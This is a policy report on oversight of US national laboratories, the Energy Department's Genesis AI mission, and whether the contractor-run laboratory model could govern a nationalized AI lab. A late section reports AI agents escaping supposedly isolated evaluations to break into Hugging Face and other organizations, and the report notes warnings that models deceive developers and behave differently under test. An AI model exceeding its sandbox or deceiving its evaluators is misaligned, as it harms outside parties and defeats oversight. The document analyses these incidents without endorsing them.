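Officials from Livermore's site office walked through parts of the laboratory more than 1,000 times a year, or about four times every working day, in addition to formal audits and inspections. Each walkthrough was meant to be less demanding than an audit. Nobody knows how many took place at other laboratories, so the figure doesn't show that Livermore was unusual.

All this inspection is meant to catch hazards and security lapses that the operator has missed or kept quiet about. In theory, the operator's own monitoring system should make most visits unnecessary, and some site offices had been able to halve their staff where that system worked well. The NNSA was not convinced that its laboratories' systems were good enough to replace federal inspectors. That was a reasonable worry after the break-in at Y-12, where the operator had rated its own security highly.

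The Army committee had imagined that fewer than ten senior officials could oversee a contractor-run laboratory. In 2015 many of the Energy Department's site offices had substantially more staff than other agencies used to oversee their own research centers. The department's headquarters offices, support centers and independent inspectors also had a say in how the laboratories worked. People told the commission that almost any of these officials could refuse a request, but only the most senior could grant it. Each level tended to add its own margin of safety, so the final decision could be much more cautious than any one official intended.

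### The laboratory that the government runs itself

The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it belongs to the same department as the contractor-run laboratories but has federal staff. Glauthier and colleagues suggested giving its research to a contractor, which they expected would strengthen ties with universities and make it easier to recruit good people.

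The comparison is weak because the laboratory had a large contracting business, and only about $70 million of its $690 million budget paid for its own research. The laboratory also had no fund for its own researchers' ideas, though that does follow from its being government-run. And the commission compared the quality of research, not how long it took to hire a scientist or buy a microscope.

The employer may not have been the main problem. Working with nearby universities greatly increased the laboratory's publications until the partnership ended in 2014, even though the staff were federal employees throughout.

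Unions representing the laboratory's staff, along with the West Virginia AFL-CIO, strongly objected to conversion. They argued that federal employees can judge companies' technology without commercial bias and can help review proposed regulations. They also said that companies share information with the laboratory because they do not see it as a competitor. This is only partly convincing, since MITRE, a contractor, holds tens of thousands of confidential industry documents for its government work.

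The unions also pointed to 41 R&D 100 Awards since 2000, a respectable number for a research program of this size. Nearly half were for work by the laboratory's own federal researchers. The unions had jobs to protect, and their nearly identical letters amount to one argument. But they were right that the commission had assumed the contractor model was better without really showing it.

In the end, the commission advised the department only to study the advantages and disadvantages of conversion carefully. As of July 2026 the department still ran the laboratory itself, according to GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*. The wider panels that Howieson and colleagues held found excellent and substandard laboratories under every arrangement, and advised against converting all laboratories from one arrangement to another.

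### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Wright ordered a first round of changes. *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang 2025) reports that they drew on ideas from all 17 laboratory directors. Wright (2025) let officials delegate more construction approvals and told the laboratories to make wider use of an NNSA approach that adapts worker safety requirements to the job when subcontractors do the construction. According to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*, he also ordered the removal of contract terms on pay and benefits that no regulation required, unless the department needed them to track its pension liabilities.

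The director of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called the order the quickest and most substantive improvement he had seen in his many years with the department. The lab directors are well placed to know which rules waste time, but they also proposed the changes and gained authority from them.

A second round, Project Velocity, went much further. It covered the department's directives, the internal rules that bind an operator when its contract lists them. In May 2026 a deputy director of Los Alamos said the department was reviewing roughly 80 of them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The department announced the first results on August 13. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that about 58 directives were revised or canceled, including 34 in the lab's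 own contract.

The new rules reached the contracts quickly. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I* lists new versions of the rules on contractors' personnel programs, laboratory-directed research and construction projects from August 18, five days later. The revision of the construction order had been on hold in March. But scientists might not notice any difference for some time. Berkeley Lab said it would spend the following weeks and months rewriting its policies, procedures and training to match.

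The clearest public account of what the department removed comes from two opponents of the changes, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the panels that fund the department. In a November letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked the department's inspector general to investigate. They counted 46 revised directives and four canceled ones, somewhat fewer than Berkeley Lab did. They said the changes had eliminated standardized accident and injury reporting and formal dispute-resolution procedures. They also asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new rules.

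The loss of standardized reports may matter most. If sites stop reporting accidents in the same way, officials will find it harder to compare sites or to tell whether the laboratories have become faster without becoming more dangerous.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) says the changes will give scientists more time for research and make better use of public money, but gives no figure for either. It also says that strong protections for workers and the public remain, and that the changes follow more than thirty years of outside advice. The claim about outside advice is partly true, but Glauthier and colleagues wanted ordinary industry standards to replace the department's rules only for work that was not nuclear, highly hazardous or classified. Project Velocity also covers the plants that make nuclear weapons.

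In March 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Wright that it could not tell which safety standards it would be reviewing that year, because the department had apparently changed how it managed and announced revisions. The board urged him to keep a process that lets safety experts comment on drafts. Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* adds that the department was weakening oversight just as it greatly expanded plutonium pit production.

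The department had already rewritten a separate set of orders, for experimental commercial reactors, without public comment. The administration wanted at least three of these reactors running by July 4, 2026. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, loosened protections for groundwater, and raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. The companies involved saw the new orders months before the public did. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reported that the department published the orders in February and said they maintained safety and security standards. The cuts were not necessarily dangerous, but secrecy prevented independent experts from checking whether they removed important protections.

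### Whether the rules come back

The changes of 2025 and 2026 partly support the case for contractor operation. Many of the rules that slow the laboratories are the department's own, so a determined secretary can remove them in months without asking Congress to rewrite civil service law. The operator also keeps its freedom over pay and can cut staff quickly, as Caltech did at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

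A later secretary can restore the rules just as easily. An earlier deputy secretary, Daniel Poneman, set out to cut the department's safety and security directives by at least half, according to Scientific American's *Safety oversight trimmed at US energy labs*. But he later issued the department's guidance on the conference limits, and in 2015 the commission still found the laboratories overburdened with requirements. The Army committee had described the same gradual return of audits, salary caps and other controls in the early 1990s.

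Removing a rule may not change what officials do. The Office of Science has been largely exempt from the department's construction order since 2011, but its officials told GAO that they still follow the order's principles. They may think the principles are sound, and they would also have to explain themselves to Congress if an exempt project failed.

National laboratories face pressure to restore controls because they spend public money and do dangerous work, and both remain true when a contractor runs them. This probably explains why contractor operation helps more with hiring a physicist than with opening a plutonium line. It also suggests that the latest changes will last longest at laboratories where little can go badly wrong, while at the weapons sites they may last only until the next serious accident.

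## The Energy Department's bid to lead federal AI through its laboratories

Under two presidents, the Energy Department has sought to have its 17 laboratories lead the federal government's work on AI. So far the laboratories mostly rely on models and computers that companies built, and Congress has offered much less money than the White House requested.

### FASST and the agreement with OpenAI

The department proposed its first version, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024. It wanted to use the laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI for science and national security. A Senate bill introduced that July would have given FASST a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, nonetheless traces AI work at the three weapons laboratories to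 FASST.

The agreement with OpenAI was much narrower and needed no new law. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI gave a price.

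The deal also had a political purpose. According to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new Trump administration and announced it at a meeting with officials and members of Congress. The announcement's grander promises, such as new treatments for disease, therefore deserve some caution. But the core of the agreement seems to have been carried out, since CSIS later described Los Alamos as running the models on Venado for national security research.

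### The Genesis Mission

In July 2025 Congress gave the department $150 million to work with industry on AI models for science and engineering, and another $115 million to the NNSA to speed up its missions with AI. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that most of the work funded by the $150 million was to be cleaning and preparing scientific data.

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within the Energy Department but gives the president's science adviser "general leadership", so the department doesn't have sole control.

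The main product is supposed to be a shared platform connecting supercomputers, scientific data, AI models for particular fields and automated laboratories. It would also include AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks, such as proposing an experiment, having a robotic laboratory perform it, and using the result to choose the next one. The order gave the secretary 270 days, or until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one scientific problem.

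An executive order can't appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, therefore wants Congress to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 percent a year. Gil has told Congress that AI can make some work 100 to 10,000 times faster. Speedups that large could still produce a much smaller overall gain, because a model that predicts a material's properties in seconds doesn't shorten the months scientists may need to make and test the material.

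It will be hard to tell whether the mission has met this goal. Gil told Congress he would look at computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. A laboratory could improve on all of these without producing better science. Some of his other goals are easier to check, such as having reliable quantum computers by 2028, which he described in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But engineers might build those computers with little help from AI.

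The department named 26 scientific challenges for the Genesis Mission in February 2026, and other agencies brought the total to 33 in July, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). It has also unveiled the platform, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. These are reasonable steps for a new program, but they are not scientific results.

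A second CSIS commentary, *The Genesis Mission*, calls the program a big bet on the country's "institutional capacity to coordinate". The department now has to coordinate 17 laboratories with more than 15 other agencies, and its finely divided budgets give some reason to doubt that it can.

### Pledges and appropriations

The sums announced for Genesis are large, but they include requests that Congress refused and credits that companies will provide instead of cash:

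| Source | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 law, for AI models and data | $150 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 law, for the NNSA | $115 million | Appropriated |
| Awards of December 2025 | $320 million | Announced; partly older programs |
| Main call for projects, 2026 | $293 million | First 278 teams chosen |
| Second-phase projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Announced for 12 projects |
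| Other federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Commitments, partly for future years |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Pledges of computing, models and tools |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Not passed |

Adding these amounts would count some money twice. For example, the July 2025 law paid for some of the December awards. The department had first invited applications for some of those awards in 2024, before Genesis existed.

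The companies' pledges are especially hard to value. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists 11 companies that made commitments in October 2026, led by Nvidia with $1 billion, AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, from a little-known news site, reports that the White House did not explain how the values were calculated or when the companies would deliver. Credits with a list price of $1 billion can cost a company much less than that to provide, and offering them may bring it long-term customers.

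The agencies' $5 billion is also uncertain. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, but by late November Congress had not settled spending for 2027.

Congress has been cautious about the Energy Department's share. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected the request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft would allow about 39 percent of that amount for Genesis work in three offices. Lawmakers may therefore have objected more to the request's size or structure than to its purpose. Meanwhile, the laboratories were operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11.

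With budgets frozen, new Genesis spending could easily take money from other research. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A year earlier, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who supports Genesis, had warned that the administration's cuts would hurt it. The administration had proposed cutting the Office of Science by 7 percent and terminated billions of dollars in grants. Congress has since protected much of the science budget. *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (Eos, 2026) reports that the Office of Science's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $8.4 billion, about 18 times the Senate's figure for Genesis.

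### What the laboratories do in practice

Venado is the clearest example of how a laboratory can use a company's model for secret work. Scientists can't send classified weapons data to an ordinary commercial chatbot, because the data would leave the government's network. Los Alamos instead put OpenAI's model on Venado, its own computer, so that scientists could use the model where the data is kept. The company still has some influence over the work. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and advice from its own researchers with security clearances.

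The laboratories also build models from scientific data. Argonne received $30 million in December 2025 for a consortium to develop "self-improving" models for science and engineering. CSIS describes models that scientists improve with results from new simulations, not AI that designs its own successor. To study how a material degrades, for example, scientists simulate many cases on a supercomputer and train a model on the results. The model can then predict further cases quickly and help them choose which simulations to run next.

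Another job is testing whether company models are dangerous. Before the Venado agreement, OpenAI worked with Los Alamos in wet laboratories, where scientists handle biological materials, to assess whether advanced models could help someone make a bioweapon. Laboratory tests can show whether a model's advice helps a person carry out a procedure, which a written test of the model's knowledge can't. Anthropic, another AI company, has worked with the NNSA on detecting conversations in which a user seeks help with nuclear weapons. A company could hardly do this work alone, because it would need classified knowledge to recognize a dangerous answer.

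Finally, the laboratories host and help design large computers. Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia will build two machines, Mission and Vision. The NNSA expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Laboratory staff are helping design them and planned to evaluate an early Nvidia server in summer 2026. Nvidia and Oracle are to build two more machines at Argonne. These projects give the government computers suited to its own research, but the laboratories will still depend on a few suppliers for chips.

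### The laboratories' own models

Argonne's best-known attempt to train a large language model is AuroraGPT, named after the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. In 2023 Intel, which supplied Aurora's chips, announced plans for scientific models with as many as a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. A model's planned size is weak evidence of how well it will work. In January 2025 the weapons laboratories turned to OpenAI for a general reasoning model. They would have had less reason to do so if AuroraGPT or another laboratory model had been as good.

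The Argonne consortium's first public release was also fairly modest. Black Engineer's *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research* describes Genesis Agent Skills, free software that ten laboratories developed to help researchers use AI coding tools. A scientist can ask a question in plain language and get specialized technical guidance. This may save a lot of time, but the software doesn't compete with the leading models.

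Meanwhile, the companies were claiming far more. In a November 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, Joel Thayer credited unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Some of those results may be wrong, and comparing them with a coding aid is not entirely fair, but the companies still seem well ahead in general reasoning.

The laboratories want to narrow the gap, at least in their own fields. Gil includes frontier models tailored to science among the mission's measurable outcomes, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (August 2026) proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including weapons test data, to "build frontier-class AI models for defense and research".

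That document is a one-page pitch from the laboratory's government affairs staff. It gives no size, cost or completion date for the models and makes them conditional on "sustained investment". "Frontier-class" is also ambiguous. A model could be the best in the world at predicting how a plutonium pit implodes, which might be enough for the weapons program, and still be much worse than a commercial model at everything else.

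A narrow model would also fit the laboratories' status as FFRDCs better. A general chatbot would be hard to justify as a special need because several companies already sell one. A model trained on the laboratories' nuclear test data would be easier to justify, since no company has its own archive of those tests.

### Data, secrecy and experience

The department's best argument for leading federal AI is its data. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the laboratories' "unique scientific data" along with their supercomputers and AI capabilities. Companies are running short of good training data from the internet, according to CSIS, while the laboratories have decades of experimental records and can generate new data through detailed simulations. Records from nuclear tests are irreplaceable because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992.

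But much of this data is raw or disorganized. Gil said experts would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field" to make it useful for AI, which sounds slow and expensive. The data might also make a model better at physics but not at anything else.

The department can also point to its long experience with secret and dangerous work. It already has guarded sites, classified networks and employees with security clearances, most of which an AI company would have to acquire. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) says the NNSA's role in Genesis includes classified AI development. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said his teams use AI to attack their own systems and improve the defenses. These advantages are real, but the department's experience didn't prevent the loss of drives at Los Alamos or the break-in at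 Y-12.

### Pay, pace and dependence

Recruitment may be the laboratories' weakest point. They can pay more than the civil service, but leading AI companies can offer their best researchers millions of dollars a year. JPL lost engineers to private space companies over much smaller differences in pay. Gil's answer is to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade. This would increase the supply of talent, but companies could hire the graduates too.

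The laboratories may also be too slow for AI. Officials announced the Mission and Vision computers in October 2025, and Vision will not be fully deployed until 2028. Large computers take time for anyone to build, but classified work adds further delays, because a laboratory has to approve a model for a secure network and new staff have to wait for clearance. By the time the laboratory approves a model, the developer may have released a better one, and the laboratory would have to repeat part of the process.

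Using company models avoids some of these problems but makes the laboratories dependent on the companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (February 2026), a report on a talk by Gil, describes access to the big technology companies' AI supercomputers as essential to the faster research he promised. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 projects, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. This is partly because the rules required large teams to have a private partner.

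A laboratory is less vulnerable to a company's change of mind if it runs the company's model on its own computer rather than reaching it over the internet. But the laboratory still needs the company for improved versions, and it may not know exactly how the company trained the model. Scientists who use the model to help assess a nuclear weapon would have to find other ways to check its answers.

Partnerships also create security risks for both sides. CSIS notes that even closed networks are not immune to attack, and that much of the work around them happens on less protected systems. A spy could steal laboratory data from a partner university or company without breaking into the laboratory. Hackers looking for a company's unreleased model might also enter a system connected with nuclear research. The government could mistake this for spying on its weapons and respond much more forcefully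 than to commercial theft.

CSIS cites no case of either happening through a laboratory's AI partnership, so the size of the risk is unclear. Its recommendations are still sensible. It wants to require strict approval and identity checks for anyone using the American Science Cloud, the department's system for sharing models and data, and to keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

### The Super Intelligence Force

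The department's claim to lead federal AI has also become less secure in Washington. On October 4, 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's approach to AI. The name doesn't mean that the government has built a superintelligent system. It follows an order Trump signed five days earlier, which told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

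Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). None of them comes from the Energy Department, and Trump's announcement gave the department's laboratories no role.

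The force is a coordinating body, not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it need not compete with Genesis for scientific work. But it has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. It could suggest that the laboratories keep testing company models or that someone else take over that job. Advocates of nationalization want AI companies put under state control, which neither Genesis nor the force does.

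## Whether the record carries over to a nationalized AI lab

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious political topic in 2026, but most proposals contained little about who would run the companies afterward.

### The debate in 2026

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would also get board seats and the power to block decisions, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian attack on the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already privately proposed a government stake to officials. Neither idea would necessarily produce anything like Los Alamos, because a government that owns shares can leave the existing managers in charge.

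The journalist Spencer Ackerman called in October for a complete government takeover of the AI companies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) adds that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry toward national defense. Paying the owners nothing would be difficult because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

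In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership and partial stakes. He argues that officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, whereas competition reveals which ideas work. This objection is strong against a single state lab with no rivals, but weaker against one that competes with private labs. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) also opposes nationalization, arguing that a change of owner would not alter a technology designed to cheapen labor.

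A few authors name the national laboratories as a model. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) suggest managing the companies' research "akin to national labs" and running their data centers like public utilities. But they also want to turn the companies into government agencies and align pay with the civil service, which would give up the clearest advantage of contractor operation, freedom from civil service pay.

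*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with officials and AI researchers, describes an arrangement closer to the contractor-operated laboratory. It concludes that the Energy Department would probably have to own a national AI project, and suggests that a consortium of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) could oversee it. Most of the specialists interviewed doubted that the government could run such a project day to day.

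Others doubt that nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. But she points out that much of the harm from AI would come from people misusing a model after its release, whereas governments don't release nuclear weapons to the public.

Los Alamos designs warheads, but the military holds them and only the president can order their use. The staff of an AI lab could use a powerful model as soon as they had trained it, so the lab's operator would have a kind of power that no operator of Los Alamos has had.

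The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a formal takeover is unlikely without a crisis. It predicts that the government will gain control in stages, through reporting rules, a say over releases, and classified work, while the companies stay private. The laboratories' record would still be useful in planning for a crisis, but only if an AI lab is similar enough to a weapons laboratory.

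### What the state could own

Changing the operator of Los Alamos was easy because the government owned the site and most of the staff stayed. An AI lab's main assets are its staff, its computers and the weights, or parameters, of its models. The government could seize the weights, but Schneier and Sanders note that models lose their value within months as newer ones appear.

The staff would be harder to keep. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a leading lab, argues that no lab has a reliable recipe for its next model, and that success depends on judgment researchers never write down, so the government could not seize it.

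The essay starts from a real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms of service, then designated it a supply chain risk. In the essay's scenario, the government next forces Anthropic to make a version of Claude that no longer refuses military tasks. A few senior researchers resign, the others work less hard, and investors lose confidence. The government then has to guarantee the company's computing bills, and it ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its rivals. Each step is plausible, but the government could stop or change course at any of them.

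The Jet Propulsion Laboratory is a closer precedent for a nationalized AI lab than the weapons laboratories are, because its engineers could leave for private space companies and many did. Few scientists left Los Alamos and Livermore when those laboratories got new operators, which seems somewhat reassuring, but a warhead designer has few other places to work. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist showing that AI researchers founded 29 new labs in two years and raised $23 billion for them.

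If the government nationalized every leading lab at once, researchers would have fewer alternatives at home, but they could still go abroad or stop working on AI. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington does, but prefers to steer them rather than seize them, partly because a seized lab could lose its best people.

A better reply is that the labs may come to need fewer people. As jhallard acknowledges, a lab that depends on 15 executives and automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Nobody knows whether automation will go that far. If it does, a government that waited to nationalize would have less to fear from resignations.

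The computers raise a different problem, because AI labs often rent them. Renting is not itself a legal obstacle, since a management and operating contract requires only that the government control the premises. But the owner of the computers also has some power. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026 after Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards.

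The government would also have to decide whether to honor the lab's spending commitments. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day 2026), a polemical opinion piece, puts Anthropic's at about $900 billion. That figure may be unreliable, but even a tenth of it would be about six times the combined budget of all 17 national laboratories in fiscal year 2014.

### What the sponsor could ask for and check

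The NNSA can tell Los Alamos fairly precisely what it wants, such as a plutonium pit that meets its specifications. A frontier AI model would be much harder to specify, because researchers don't know in advance what it will be able to do. Officials would probably rely on test scores, audits and checklists, as jhallard predicts, because they could not easily see how fast the lab was learning from its experiments. The lab could earn good grades while falling behind. In 2014, the NNSA recorded a perfect score for Los Alamos on second-level weapons milestones even though the lab's plutonium facility was largely shut.

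The operator would also know far more than its sponsor. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes complaints from dozens of people in government and at AI labs that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. It recommends that overseers talk directly to researchers and protect whistleblowers. The interviews are anonymous, so the complaints are hard to check, but they resemble what happened at Y-12, where the operator reported overruns too late.

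An AI model is in one respect easier to judge than a warhead. The government doesn't explode warheads to check that they work, but it can run a model thousands of times and ask outside experts to do the same. A sponsor with good testers could therefore learn a lot about a finished model without trusting the operator.

Testing would be less reliable if a model behaved differently when observed. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that AI systems are getting better at deceiving their developers about what they can do. Tests also wouldn't show whether another operator could have built a better model for the same money. The government has the same difficulty judging the operators of the weapons laboratories, but it would matter more in a race with private companies and China.

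### Customers and competition

The Energy Department's laboratories have never had much commercial revenue, whereas the leading AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year. As jhallard explains, these companies use customer feedback to train new models, and growing revenue makes it easier to raise money for more computers. If a nationalized lab stopped selling its models, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue, and the lab would have to find another source of feedback.

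An FFRDC could hardly continue such a business, because of the limits on competing with private firms.

Congress could avoid this conflict by making the lab contractor-operated without FFRDC status, as at Pantex, or by passing an exemption. The government could also keep the research and license the finished models to companies. Each of these options would make the lab less like the existing national laboratories, so their record would be a weaker argument for it.

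Schneier and Sanders would reply that there may be no profitable market to lose. They argue that models are expensive to build, quickly become outdated and face competition from free alternatives only a few months behind. Their proposal applies only if investors reject the companies, and the evidence since then is mixed. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had postponed its public share sale, but Day reports that Anthropic priced its own at $81.3 billion in November. If that is right, investors had not rejected Anthropic, and taking it over would be far more expensive than rescuing a failed company.

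### Who else could run it

The threat of replacing an operator works only if someone else can do the job. Several teams competed to run Los Alamos in 2018, partly because they mostly had to offer management. The lab's staff, including its weapons designers, stayed under the new operator.

The same might be possible at an AI lab. If the government required a separate company that did nothing but run the lab, that company could change owners while the researchers kept working. Universities, engineering firms and nonprofits such as Battelle could then bid to run the lab, even though none of them has built a leading model.

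But replacing the operator would work only if researchers were loyal to the lab rather than to its managers. Senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with the company about safety. OpenAI's former chief scientist and former chief technology officer have also founded their own labs. If the original managers lost the contract, they might take the best researchers with them, leaving the new operator with the buildings and an outdated model.

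Rival AI companies are the other obvious bidders. They have the necessary knowledge, but the winner would see the methods of a competitor the government had just nationalized. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership modeled on the Joint Strike Fighter, in which one lead contractor works with subcontractors from allied countries. That would let several companies contribute, but the government would still depend heavily on the lead contractor.

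The lab's former owner would probably be the strongest bidder for the first contract to run it, and might be the only credible one. The University of California had a similar advantage at Los Alamos. Newer AI labs could eventually provide more competition, but fewer than 35 percent of those The Economist counted had released a commercial product.

### Theft, secrecy and control

Supporters of nationalization often assume that the state would be better at security, and in 2026 they could cite many failures at private labs. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realized that its agents were probably responsible on July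 20, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, over 1,300 employees of leading labs signed an open letter urging the industry to slow down.

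These failures resemble the missing drives and the waste drum accident at Los Alamos. Private AI labs and weapons laboratories have both relied on safeguards that nobody had checked well enough. Nobody can say which have done worse, because the two groups handle different hazards and the number of incidents each has missed is unknown.

The state has an advantage in protecting secrets from foreign spies, because the weapons laboratories already have the guards, networks and cleared staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that some security specialists thought the theft of a leading lab's weights was the most likely outcome if nothing changed. But the weapons laboratories' security record is less reassuring. Staff at Los Alamos could eventually notice that the lost drives were missing because they were physical objects, but a spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original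 in place, so the theft would be harder to notice.

According to the same study, data centers can't be made secure enough against China after they are built, so a nationalized lab might need a new one. The government's record in construction would then matter as well as its record in security. The NNSA's reported overruns exclude supercomputers, so they don't show how far a secure data center would go over budget. But the site would need strict security, and officials would want it quickly. Similar urgency contributed to the costly early start on Britain's MENSA.

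Preventing an AI system from acting outside its limits is a different task from protecting secrets. A security clearance does not stop an agent from attacking another company's website. The laboratories have long experience with dangerous materials such as plutonium, but those materials do not act on their own, as an AI agent can. State ownership might still help by removing commercial pressure to release models early, although a race with China could create similar pressure.

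The government can also share its security expertise without owning an AI lab. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the Energy Department and its laboratories natural starting points for partnerships in secure AI development. It argues that companies should not have to pay a disproportionate share of the cost of security measures that mainly protect the country.

### A Los Alamos contract for an AI lab

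Suppose the government took over an AI company and hired an operator on the terms of Triad's contract at Los Alamos. The lab would cost $10 billion a year, an amount chosen only for illustration. The fees in the table scale with the cost:

| | Los Alamos, Triad's first year | Hypothetical AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly cost | $1,796 million | $10,000 million |
| Fixed fee | $18.0 million | $100 million |
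| Maximum performance fee | $22.9 million | $128 million |
| Maximum total fee | $40.8 million | $227 million |
| Length | Five years, plus five one-year options | Same |
| Penalty for replacing a key manager early without permission | Three years of that person's pay | Same |

The yearly evaluation would give the operator little financial reason to worry about safety. In 2025, about 15 percent of the fee at risk at Los Alamos depended on safety, security and business operations together. With the same share at the AI lab, an operator that failed completely on all three would lose about $19 million, or 0.2 percent of the lab's yearly cost.

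A penalty for serious failures, like the one at Los Alamos after the waste drum accident, would matter more. It could put almost all of the $227 million at risk if the lab's agents broke into another company. But the Los Alamos penalty depended on the cost of the damage, and a stolen model might cause no measurable loss for years.

The fee might also have to cover the part of high salaries that the government refuses to reimburse, and jhallard mentions pay packages at Meta worth tens of millions of dollars. Ten researchers earning $20 million each would cost the operator $200 million if it had to pay them out of its fee. The government could agree to reimburse such salaries, but Congress would probably object. The clause about key managers would not help much, because it penalizes an operator for moving people but can't stop them from resigning.

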